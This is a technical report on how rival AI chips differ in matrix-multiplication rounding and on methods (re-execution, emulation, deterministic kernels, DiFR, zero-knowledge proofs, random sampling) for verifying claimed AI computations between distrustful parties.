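1. It multiplies eight pairs of numbers and keeps the eight products exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the accumulator.
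3. It shifts all nine numbers to that exponent, in a window with 2 bits before the binary point and 24 after it. Any bits that fall off the right-hand end are lost, without rounding.
4. It adds the nine numbers as if they were integers. The sum can need up to 30 bits, because adding nine numbers can carry into four more places.
5. It brings the sum back to fp32 form and again cuts off the excess bits without rounding.

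The result becomes the accumulator for the next eight products.

A sum near 1 shows the effect of the window. Let u be the gap between 1 and the next larger fp32 number, 2⁻²³ or about 0.00000012. If a unit adds eight products of u/4 each to an accumulator of 1, the true total is 1 + 2u, which fp32 can hold. In the A100, the last place in the window is worth u/2, so all eight products are truncated to zero and the answer is 1. The table applies the published models of other units to this sum, and to the same sum with products of u/8.

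| Matrix unit, 16-bit (fp16) inputs | How it adds | 1 + eight products of u/4 | 1 + eight products of u/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 products with the accumulator; last place worth u; truncates | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia A100, L40S | 8 products with the accumulator; last place worth u/2; truncates | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H100, B200 | 16 products with the accumulator; last place worth u/4; truncates | 1 + 2u | 1 |
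| AMD MI100 (CDNA 1) | 4 products with the accumulator, exactly; then rounds to nearest | 1 + 2u | 1 |
| AMD MI250 (CDNA 2) | Pairs, then pairs of pairs, then the accumulator; rounds to nearest each time | 1 + 2u | 1 |
| AMD MI300X (CDNA 3) | 8 products first, then the accumulator; several kinds of rounding | 1 + 2u | 1 + u |
| Exact answer | | 1 + 2u | 1 + u |

The MI100 gets the last sum wrong even though it adds exactly within each group of four. Four products of u/8 add up to u/2, which brings the total to 1 + u/2. This is a tie, and the MI100 rounds it down to 1. The same happens with the next group of four.

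The AMD rows come from *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026). AMD changed the method in each of the three generations. CDNA 2 also replaces extremely small numbers with zero, while the generations before and after it keep them. Xie and colleagues connect that reduced range with reports of worse accuracy in training. In CDNA 3, part of the rounding always goes down, towards minus infinity. For example, adding 1 and a number slightly larger than u/2 gives 1, but changing the sign of both inputs gives −(1 + u), even though the exact sums differ only in sign.

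The result can depend on a product's factors as well as its value. Khattak and Mikaitis had the V100 add two products of size u to a third product of 2.25. The answer was 2.25 + 2u when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when it came from 1 × 2.25. The unit sets its window by the exponents of the two factors, which differ between the two cases. The formula D ← D + AB does not specify this behaviour, so a specification meant to fix the last bit would have to include it.

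These models are inferred from tests that cover very little of the possible input. Sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers have about 10⁷⁷ combinations, and Khattak and Mikaitis tried about ten million per case. One oddity in how Nvidia's units treat very small numbers was found only because a GitHub user reported a mismatch. Khattak and colleagues found that Xie and colleagues' written description of CDNA 3 gives 31 bits at a step where the hardware keeps 32, though the software published with that description correctly uses 32. The evidence is more than enough to establish that the units differ, but it is weaker evidence that anyone outside the makers knows their complete behaviour. Neither group modelled Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend.

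Makers can build matrix units with standard arithmetic. The A100's 64-bit matrix unit performs an ordinary sequence of IEEE 754 operations in a fixed order, and all three AMD generations treat 32-bit inputs that way. Khattak and Mikaitis say that makers depart from the standard for the smaller formats used in AI because rounding after every addition takes extra circuitry and neural networks tend to tolerate small errors. Nvidia's H100 and B200 use the same arithmetic for 16-bit inputs, so a maker can also keep its arithmetic unchanged from one generation to the next.

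### Whole models on five makers' hardware

*Mind the Gap* tests how far entire AI models diverge across chips when the makers' software is included. Wen and colleagues collected about 4,000 distinct models from public sources, cut them into pieces and recombined the pieces into 100,000 synthetic models. They ran these with identical random inputs on an Nvidia H200, an AMD MI300X, an Intel Max 1100, a Huawei Ascend 910B and an Apple M4 Pro, all through PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks. Many models failed on at least one platform, often because Huawei's or Apple's software lacked an operator (a named step such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution). That left 87,840 models to compare.

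Outputs differed from Nvidia's for 0.2% of models on AMD, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on Apple. But the experiment counted two outputs as equal if they differed by no more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value. For an output near 1, that margin is about five thousand times u. Nearly all of the differences in the table above were therefore too small for the experiment to detect, and AMD's 99.8% agreement is no evidence that an MI300X ever produces the same bits as an H200.

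Most of the differences that exceeded the margin had causes other than the order of addition. The team found 13 faulty operators on Huawei's platform and 11 on Apple's. One of Apple's corrupted its data when adding more than 65,536 elements of padding to a list. Platforms also handled infinities and "not a number", the code a chip returns for an invalid calculation, differently. Apple's software sometimes silently turned that code into zero. On AMD, one operator gave three different outputs over 10,000 identical runs when its input contained repeated positions.

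A shared instruction set would remove few of these faults, because most of them are in software above the instructions. Huawei's result still matters for any scheme involving Chinese and American chips, since about one model in twenty fell outside even a generous margin. Some of those discrepancies could disappear as Huawei's software matures. The study covers one accelerator at a time and one set of software versions from 2025.

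### Candidates for a common specification

None of the existing candidates was designed to make rival AI chips agree to the last bit, though several cover part of the problem.

| Candidate | What it defines | Result fixed to the last bit? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V vector extension | Instructions on rows of numbers | Yes for single operations and ordered sums; no for unordered sums | Ratified in 2021 |
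| RISC-V matrix extensions | Instructions on blocks of numbers | Undecided | In draft in 2025 |
| PTX | Nvidia's virtual instructions | Not for floating-point matrix instructions | Controlled by Nvidia |
| OCP microscaling formats | How to store small numbers | No | Published in 2023 |
| IEEE P3109 | Small formats and operations on them | For one operation, but not for the order of a long sum | In draft in 2025 |
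| Instruction-Level Abstraction | A way of writing specifications | Only if its users write the arithmetic in full | Academic method, 2018 |
| Kernel Contracts | What an operator must compute | Normally within a tolerance | Proposal, 2026 |

RISC-V's vector extension gives programmers two ways to add up a row of floating-point numbers. One instruction must add them in sequence, while a faster one lets the chip designer choose the order. Designers also choose the length of the vector registers, and programs usually adapt to it. A program that keeps one running total for each position in the register will therefore group its additions differently on a chip with longer registers, even though both chips carry out every instruction as specified. In 2025 RISC-V task groups were still drafting two kinds of matrix extension, one that reuses the vector registers and one that adds separate matrix storage.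 The groups can define the arithmetic for a matrix block before many chips depend on it, but members who already have matrix hardware have a reason to resist, since any exact rule would probably make some of that hardware non-compliant.

PTX can run on chips with very different internals. However, Nvidia's manual doesn't specify the order of accumulation or the rounding in floating-point matrix instructions, so the same instruction can give different results on different chips. Khattak and Mikaitis ran the same PTX instruction for 8-bit floating-point inputs on two Nvidia GPUs. On the L40S, it used an 8-bit matrix unit that keeps 13 bits after the binary point. On the H100, Nvidia's software converted the inputs to fp16, split the products into two interleaved groups and used the 16-bit unit, which keeps 25 bits. The H100 also has an 8-bit unit that keeps 13 bits, but programs reach it through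 a different PTX instruction. A virtual instruction set shared by several makers would have the same problem unless it specified the accumulation and rounding and every maker's translator followed that specification.

Format standards have a narrower purpose. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry association for data-centre hardware, publishes the microscaling formats, in which a group of 32 small numbers shares one scale factor. Agreement on formats is useful because chips can otherwise interpret the same bits differently. In the version of the 8-bit format E4M3 that AMD's CDNA 3 uses, an ordinary number has half the value that the same bits have in OCP's version, so copying raw data between chips that use different versions would corrupt it. But as Khattak and Mikaitis note, OCP does not standardise arithmetic. P3109, a project of the engineers' association IEEE, goes further and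 defines operations, each as an exact result rounded by a stated rule. The result of a long sum can still depend on the order of the additions, as in the example of 2048, 1 and 1.

The Instruction-Level Abstraction has no such limit, because a next-state function can describe any arithmetic, including a 26-bit window with truncation. Xie and colleagues' nine algorithms, written from outside the chipmakers after the chips went on sale, are close to being next-state functions for matrix instructions. But the method cannot make chipmakers agree on which function to use.

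*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) starts from the operator. It argues that kernels, the programs that carry out an operator on a particular chip, disagree largely because nobody has written down what they should compute. "Supports FP8" (8-bit floating point) can mean at least four combinations of input format, accumulator and output format, and by Veit's account their results differ by around 1%. His contracts have eight parts, including conditions on the inputs, a reference computation, a permitted error and a test procedure. For FlashAttention-3, a widely used kernel for the attention step in language models, the numerical contract allows a relative error of 0.5% with 8-bit inputs against a 32-bit reference. Veit says such limits must come from the number format and the operator, because a limit copied from the measured error of one maker's kernel would make that kernel correct by definition.

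A separate contract requires FlashAttention-3 to produce identical bits in 100 repeated runs, but only on the same hardware with the same software. Neither contract requires chips from two makers to produce identical results. The notation could express such a requirement by setting the permitted error to zero and using another maker's system as the reference, but few existing pairs of chips could meet it.

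### Whether the instruction is the right level

An instruction is small enough to define completely, and tools can compare the definition with a circuit. But one number in the output of a language model's matrix multiplication may be the sum of several thousand products, while a typical A100 instruction with 16-bit inputs adds only sixteen, and software arranges the rest of the addition. According to Cankaya, Nvidia's libraries divide the work differently depending on the shapes of the matrices, the number format and the library version, so processing more requests at once can change the order of addition.

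Some kernels also use atomic additions, in which many parallel threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they arrive. That order depends on timing, which the instruction set deliberately leaves open, so timing can change the result. Forcing a fixed order can slow a kernel substantially. Veit cites a measurement in which it reduced FlashAttention-3's speed by up to 37.9% in one phase of training on Nvidia's H800. The slowdown varies a good deal between kernels, though, and Cankaya notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own deterministic kernels.

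If two chips implemented the same fully defined instructions and ran the same machine program without atomic additions, the instruction-level specification would be enough, because the program would determine every remaining choice. But both chips would have to use the same block shapes and division of work, even where these suited one chip badly.

An operator-level contract could specify the order in which a matrix multiplication adds its products and how it rounds, while each maker keeps its own instruction set, as Nvidia and Huawei do now. Such a contract is practical on today's chips if it allows results to differ within a tolerance. But requiring identical bits would restrict hardware design nearly as much as a common instruction would, because a matrix unit that adds sixteen products at a time generally cannot reproduce the rounding of one that adds eight. To match it, a maker would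 have to emulate the other unit with slower general-purpose circuits or build one that works the same way.

Whether someone defines the sum matters more than the level at which they define it. The definition need not be long. It would state how many products a block adds, the width of the window, where the accumulator enters, the rounding, and the order in which blocks combine. Xie and colleagues' simulator for all ten architectures is about 2,800 lines of Python.

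A specification can also fix the result without fixing the order of addition, by requiring the unit to add all the products exactly and round once at the end. AMD's CDNA 1 does this within each group of products, but not across a whole sum, and AMD dropped it for 16-bit inputs in the next generation. Exact addition is difficult because the register must cover the full range of possible products. For fp16, that takes about 80 bits, plus room for carries. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training that has a much wider range, it takes more than 500 bits, compared with 26 in the A100's window.

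Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integer sums involve no rounding, so they come out the same in any order as long as the total fits in the register. Some AI models can run largely on 8-bit integers. But a language model labeled "INT8" or "INT4" often only stores its parameters as integers, and the chip converts them back to floating point before multiplying and adding. Cankaya found that some such models gave different outputs from one run to the next on the same GPU. He traced this to a conversion kernel that used floating-point atomic additions.

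## Checking a computation by repeating it on different chips

A party that doubts a claim about an AI computation can run the computation again and compare the results. Engineers call this re-execution. The party that makes the claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. A government might claim, for example, that a data centre ran only an approved model, and a rival government might want to check this on chips it built itself. The argument that it could do so has five steps:

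1. The prover commits to a record of its inputs and outputs before it knows which entries the verifier will check.
2. The recorded program determines the result completely, down to each rounding.
3. The verifier can reproduce that result.
4. A mismatch therefore means that the claim was false or that something malfunctioned.
5. The verifier needs to check only a small random sample, because a prover who makes many false claims will almost certainly see one of them picked.

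The argument applies to what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one who cheats only when the chance of getting caught is low. It barely applies to a state willing to break an agreement openly.

### Committing to the record

The usual commitment is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so a prover who has handed over the hash cannot later swap the file. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes giving the verifier only signed hashes, because the records contain customers' data and business secrets. When the verifier picks a hash, the prover enters the matching record into a sealed checking system that reveals only an agreed result.

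A prover cannot store every intermediate value a model computes. Cankaya suggests hashing one set of values late in the computation, such as the last layer's values at the last token of a long text (a token is a word or part of a word). Almost any change to the model, the input or the arithmetic alters those values. But changing even a single bit produces an unrelated hash, so the verifier must reproduce the values exactly.

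Genuine internal values also don't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it, and commit to the resulting values. To rule this out, the verifier must also repeat the choice of each token, which requires the seed of the provider's random-number generator.

### Fixing the program down to each rounding

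Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even when no randomness is intended. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs. The main cause is server load, which changes how many users' requests a server processes together in a batch, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. Many engineers had blamed atomic additions, whose order depends on timing, but in a 2025 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the US AI company Thinking Machines Lab says that a forward pass (one run of the model over its input) usually contains none.

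This variation disappears once the verifier knows the batch size. Cankaya ran many models on unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used software packages. Repeated runs gave identical bits whenever he kept the chip model, software, number format, division between GPUs and batch size the same. The only exceptions were the integer-format models whose conversion kernel used atomic additions. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. He concludes that a prover has to record:

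- the model of the chip;
- the exact weights (the model's parameters), in the number format used;
- how the prover divided the model between GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating answers;
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at each forward pass.

Most items on this list rarely change, and the batch size is one integer per pass. A server that mixes prompt reading and generation in one pass must also record the status and length of each request. The list covers only the arithmetic, so the verifier also needs the seed and sampling settings.

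Software versions are probably the easiest item to get wrong. When Cankaya updated Nvidia's CUDA software on an A100 from version 11.8 to 12.1, the model's internal values changed by 1 to 5%, but going from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a driver update can have the same effect, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when the program loads.

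Yang and colleagues also wrote a tool that checks whether two compiled kernels will always return the same bits. They tried it on 51,152 compiled configurations for Nvidia's GB300, and tests on the hardware confirmed every equivalence it certified. The tool fails to certify some equivalent kernels, but for a verifier that is a safer error than certifying kernels that differ. A second version works on AMD's machine code, but neither version can compare an Nvidia kernel with an AMD one.

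### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests share the batch. An ordinary kernel may split a long sum across idle parts of the GPU when the batch is small and combine the pieces afterwards. A batch-invariant kernel always divides the work the same way, even when another way would be faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers replaced the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention with batch-invariant ones, and how the inference engine SGLang adopted the approach.

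Thinking Machines Lab's version reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. DeepSeek made the slowdown smaller by writing its own matrix library for its V4 model. According to a summary by Yang and colleagues, the library avoids splitting sums wherever it can. For training, DeepSeek replaces atomic additions by giving each of the GPU's multiprocessors its own buffer and adding up the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual split method in most important cases.

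With these kernels, the prover no longer has to record the batch size. But the result still depends on the chip, so an A100 and an H100 running the same batch-invariant software can produce different results.

Batch-invariant kernels also remove a possible sign of cheating. With ordinary kernels, a prover who secretly adds requests to a batch may change the rounding of the declared ones, so that a rerun at the declared batch size fails to match. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels that are sensitive to batch size. In his tests, however, batch size stopped affecting the results of prompt reading for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results during generation. A prover who knew these patterns could add requests in cases where they would not change the declared results.

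### Using the same kind of chip

The most direct way to reproduce a result is to run the prover's software on the same model of chip. Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven Nvidia products, and each product gave identical results in all ten runs. The two versions of the A100 also matched each other, and two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 all matched one another. All other pairs differed, even the A100 and the A40, which Nvidia sells as the same generation.

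This method requires the prover only to keep records and the verifier to rerun each sample once. But the verifier has to obtain the same kind of chips the prover uses and trust them. If both sets of chips share a design error or a hidden function, they can produce the same wrong answer.

### Emulating the prover's chip

A verifier who lacks the prover's chip can imitate the chip's arithmetic in software. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hawkeye* for matrix multiplication on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, in two 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. They worked out the order in which the GPUs add numbers much as Xie and colleagues did, using huge values that cancel and tiny values that rounding can erase. Their CPU program matched the GPUs' results on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 blocks and on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, but they did not test it on a whole AI model.

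One of their examples shows why a model of the chip alone may not be enough. A sum of four products came out as 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Yet they found in tests that the two chip generations add in the same way, and Khattak and Mikaitis's published model of these chips gives 0 for both. The software may have grouped the products differently on the A100.

Cankaya's emulator also covers the software. It runs on ordinary CPUs and predicts every bit of the intermediate values in Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. Its model of the matrix units comes from earlier work, including Khattak and Mikaitis's, but it also had to match many other details. The GPU rounds to 16 bits whenever it writes certain results to memory. Nvidia's sine and cosine functions differ slightly from a CPU's. The attention kernel processes the text in blocks and rescales its running total,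 so the emulator has to use the same blocks. In one place the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice.

The hardest part was cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library for matrix multiplication. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how it selects kernels, so he queried it for each matrix shape and recorded the results in a catalogue. He also tested the emulator against CUTLASS, a set of Nvidia kernels with public source code. A transformer model like Qwen3-4B alternates attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

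| Part of Qwen3-4B | A100 | L40S | L40 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, CUTLASS | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Feed-forward block, cuBLAS | Exact | Exact | 42% of outputs differ at 256 tokens, 17% at 8,000 | Exact from 250 to 4,000 tokens, not at 100 |
| Attention block, 4,000 tokens | Exact | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Whole model | Exact at 32 and 250 tokens | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

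In the best-known result, the emulator and the GPU agreed on all of about 71 million values in the attention block at 4,000 tokens. Cankaya tabulates this only for the A100. The values all come from one of the model's 36 layers, so they test one procedure very thoroughly but not a wide range of situations. On the L40, the emulator's results differed from cuBLAS's because the emulator was following CUTLASS's order of addition in that comparison. On the H100, the mismatch at 100 tokens came from a family of closed kernels that Cankaya had not modelled.

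Yang and colleagues' work could probably fill that gap. They ran experiments on the H100, GB200 and GB300 to reconstruct the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers, then wrote kernels that return the same bits. These kernels run on the same GPU as cuBLAS, so they reproduce Nvidia's software but not its hardware.

Cankaya's paper is a single preprint. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips and dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Most leading models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their parts. He inspected the code of one such model and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but he has not emulated one. He also tested only inference, which means running a finished model. Training adds a backward pass, and some common kernels for that pass use atomic additions, though deterministic alternatives exist.

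CPUs are slow at this work, but the verifier needs to repeat very little of it. Cankaya considers a verifier that repeats 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. By his estimate, the raw arithmetic would occupy about three large server CPUs, and imitating the GPU's order of addition would multiply that by at least ten. His most demanding case, 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, would need about 275 CPUs for the raw arithmetic and thousands to imitate the GPU's order of addition as well. He derived these figures by counting operations rather than timing the emulator.

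### Fixing the order of addition on every chip

The prover and verifier can also agree to use software that adds numbers in the same order on any chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library, RepOps, that does this. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes different output numbers in parallel but adds the products for each one in sequence. It works in 32-bit floating point (FP32). Most GPUs already share a specification for this arithmetic, the IEEE 754 standard, so no one has to model a particular chip.

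Arun and colleagues tested RepOps on Nvidia's T4, RTX 3090 and A100, one GPU at a time. On the A100, a Llama model with one billion parameters took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train with RepOps than with ordinary software. On the older T4, it took 218% longer to run and 374% longer to train. With RepOps, an eight-billion-parameter model took about twice as long to run on an A100.

These percentages understate the slowdown for most AI companies because the baseline is ordinary FP32 software. Companies normally use 16-bit or smaller formats on matrix units, which Badash and colleagues say are at least ten times as fast as general-purpose circuits for some calculations. RepOps cannot provide its guarantee on those units because their arithmetic doesn't follow the standard.

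Verde itself is a procedure for settling disputes. A client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power works out which one is wrong:

1. Both providers send hashes of the model's state at intervals during training, and the referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge.
2. The providers rerun that interval with closer checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single training step.
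3. They send hashes for every operator in that step. The referee finds the first operator whose details differ.
4. If the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee runs that one operator.

With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers rerun less than 6% of the job. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources the model does. The procedure guarantees the right answer only if at least one provider is honest, because two providers who agree on a false answer never trigger a dispute. A verifier can meet this condition by acting as the second provider, but it must then run the whole job itself.

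### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues let the results differ a little and test whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain. Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses only the text that the model produced. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The usual sampling software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed draws the same noise. If the prover reports token t and the verifier arrives at token v, the divergence is

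δ = (score of v + T × noise of v) − (score of t + T × noise of t),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. When both sides pick the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time, δ is zero. If rounding tips a near tie, δ is small. A different model will more often produce large values. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold from honest runs.

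The experiments used three models with up to 30 billion parameters on Nvidia A100 and H200 GPUs. Token-DiFR distinguished the genuine model from one with its weights cut to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In a second method, Activation-DiFR, the prover also sends a compressed sample of the model's internal values. This method detected the 4-bit model from two tokens.

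Changing chips makes small deviations harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from both GPU types, the basic test on the largest model could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a bug that, 1% of the time, chose at random between the top two tokens. Other ways of combining the scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. To detect the 8-bit working memory with the same high accuracy, Activation-DiFR required 7.25 bytes per token between an A100 and an H200, but only 0.28 bytes between two H200s.

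Cankaya measured how much of this information remains detectable after a change from an A100 to an H100. A different 4-bit weight format changed the results by more than 20 times the normal difference between the chips. Changing the batch size or the number of GPUs that shared each layer made no detectable difference. A verifier who relies on a tolerance would therefore miss secret additions to a batch, which an exact comparison sometimes reveals. The tolerance also gives a prover some choice of tokens, which it could use to hide messages in the text. Karvonen and colleagues' method can limit the amount of hidden information but cannot eliminate it.

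DiFR adds almost no overhead for the prover. The verifier can feed in the whole text at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token. Doing so changes the order of addition, so it normally can't be used when results must match exactly. Both DiFR methods require access to the model's weights. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines DiFR with network monitoring on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

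| Approach | Chips tested | Cost | What can escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of chip | A100, A40, L40S, H100, H200 | One rerun per sample | Faults and hidden functions that both copies share |
| Emulation | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | At least tens of CPUs for a modest daily sample | Extra work that leaves the declared results unchanged |
| RepOps with Verde | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | 58% to 374% more time for a 1-billion-parameter model, on both sides | A false answer on which all providers agree |
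| DiFR | A100, H200 | One fast rerun per sample | Small deviations and messages within the tolerance |

All the chips in the table come from Nvidia, so none of these experiments used one maker's GPU to check another's. DiFR would be the easiest to extend to a second maker, because the verifier could set its threshold from honest runs on both makers' chips. But Wen and colleagues' comparison of Huawei's Ascend with Nvidia's H200 suggests that a threshold loose enough to accept every honest difference would also hide many dishonest ones.

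### Proofs that need no matching chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. The prover rewrites the computation as a set of equations over whole numbers and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. The verifier can check this proof on any computer in milliseconds to seconds, without seeing the private model or data.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computing time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported proving times. Proving one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes nearly 15 minutes on an A100. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One company claims 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on an H100, which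 would be much faster, but the figure comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

The proving systems Xia and colleagues measured also convert models to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic first. The proof then covers the converted model, which may differ from the floating-point model the prover normally runs. Like re-execution, a proof covers only the computations the prover declares.

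### What a mismatch means

Possible causes of a mismatch, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, include a covert evasion attempt, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray and an error in the checking software. The check deters less if a prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. The draft recommends that both sides test the system for typical false alarms in advance and agree on a procedure for investigating other mismatches.

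Yang and colleagues found harmless mismatches in practice. Of the 110,813 matrix shapes they tested on the GB300, 60 gave a different result because a bug in cuBLAS left out the end of some very long sums. An honest prover using cuBLAS would fail a check against correct software on those shapes. A wrong version number in the prover's records would also cause a mismatch.

Repeating the check can rule out a chance fault on the verifier's side. Verde's search for the first differing operator would be useful even without a second provider, as long as the prover can reproduce its own run. If the two sides first diverge in a matrix multiplication of an unusual shape, they can look for a library bug. If the weights already differ, that suggests the two sides used different models.

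### How many computations to check

Suppose that a fraction p of the prover's records is false and the verifier picks k records at random. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so all k miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks 3,200 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. If the prover falsifies only 0.01% of records, the same 3,200 checks have about a 27% chance of detecting it, and reaching 96% takes 32,000 checks. At 3,200 checks a day, a prover who falsifies 0.1% of records for two days has a 99.8% chance of being caught.

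A small fraction can still be a lot of computing. Cankaya cites about two trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI models. At that volume, 0.1% is two billion tokens a day, or more than 300,000 requests of 6,000 tokens.

The formula assumes that the verifier picks records independently and that the prover cannot predict the picks. Cankaya reaches 3,200 by taking 50 batches of 64 requests each. If the prover falsifies whole batches, this gives only 50 independent picks, and the chance of detection falls from 96% to about 5%. Picking 3,200 requests, each from a different batch, avoids this. An emulator should be able to check a single request from a batch, because in Cankaya's tests the other requests in the batch affected its result only through their number.

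The calculation also assumes that the check never makes a mistake. If the check detects a false record only half the time, 3,200 picks catch the prover about 80% of the time. False alarms are a bigger problem for methods that allow a tolerance than for exact comparison. Karvonen and colleagues set their tests to flag 1% of honest batches of tokens. If each pick were one such test, 3,200 honest records would produce about 32 false alarms. An exact comparison should produce almost none once the two sides have dealt with bugs like the one in cuBLAS.

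Most importantly, the records must be complete, because a computation that the prover never recorded cannot be picked, however large the sample. Sampling can show that the records are mostly true, but showing that none are missing requires other evidence, such as monitoring of the data centre's network traffic and an inventory of its chips.

### What a common specification would still save

Rivals can check a computation exactly without a shared instruction set if the verifier has a precise emulator of the prover's chip. But someone has to build an emulator for each new chip design, and so far that has required access to the chip. Cankaya's emulator runs without a GPU, but he and the researchers whose work he used first ran many tests on real GPUs. A verifier could not run those tests on a chip that its rival doesn't share.

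The maker could solve this by publishing the exact arithmetic its chip uses. This would spare the verifier most of the reverse engineering without requiring the two sides to build chips that calculate alike. It would also make mismatches easier to interpret, because the verifier could compare the chip's results with the official specification instead of an outsider's best guess.

A common specification would make checking faster, because the verifier could rerun the work on its own accelerators instead of CPUs. This would allow much larger samples and perhaps make it practical to check training. Both sides could also use the same software to check each other's work.

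Even with a shared instruction set, the prover's records of weights, software and batch sizes would still be needed, and the order in which software combines the results of many instructions could still vary. Yang and colleagues designed a short description for this part of a matrix multiplication. It specifies where the kernel splits a long sum, and how and in which number formats it combines the pieces, but omits settings that affect only speed. They write that two machines with the same description should produce identical bits.

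However, they tested this only between kernels on the same GPU. Their description assumes that a matrix instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once, but Khattak and Mikaitis found that Nvidia's units cut off bits before adding. The difference did not matter in the same-GPU test, where both kernels used the same circuits, but it would matter in a comparison between two makers' chips. The two sides would therefore need a description of this kind for the software and an exact rule for the arithmetic inside each instruction.

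## Whether a chip does only what its specification says

An exact rule for a chip's arithmetic is useful only if the chip follows it. People often treat this as a single question of whether the chip is trustworthy, but a verifier needs evidence for three separate claims:

- The chip gives the results that its specification requires.
- It has no further function.
- Nobody has altered it since someone checked it.

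Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in 2018, extracted secret data from processors that returned the specified results. Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025) explain in *RISCover* that such attacks read traces left in a processor's internal state while it still follows its specification. Even if a chip passes every laboratory test, that is little evidence about the chip in the rack if someone could have swapped them in transit.

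| Evidence | Correct results | No further function | No later alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test programs | For the cases tested | No | No |
| Mathematical proof about the design | For every case the proof covers, if the chip matches the design | Only within what the proof covers | No |
| Comparing several makers' chips | Wherever a fault makes them disagree | Finds some undocumented instructions | No |
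| Images of the silicon | No | Finds many changed circuits, if the inspector has the layout | For the chips imaged, which the process destroys |
| Repeating earlier tests | Only for the same cases | No | Finds changes that the tests trigger |
| Seals, cameras and guards | No | No | Yes, unless someone defeats them |

### Checking results against a reference model

A manual in English can be misread, and a computer can't run it, so RISC-V International also maintains a reference model in Sail, a language that researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh developed for describing instruction sets. The model's entry for an add instruction takes a few lines, which read two registers, add their contents, drop any digit that doesn't fit, and write the result to a third register. Software converts the model into an emulator, which runs programs and gives the correct state after each instruction. Software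 also converts it into definitions for proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs. The emulator has long relied on a separate C library for floating-point arithmetic, so the Sail text on its own was least complete for the kind of arithmetic that AI uses most.

Architectural tests are short programs that run an instruction on chosen inputs and store the results in memory. The tester compares these with the results from the reference model. These tests are good at finding places where a designer misread the manual, but they cover very few inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, so a machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test addition on all of them. In 1994 Intel had to replace Pentium processors because five entries were missing from a table that the chip used for division. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions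 gave a wrong result.

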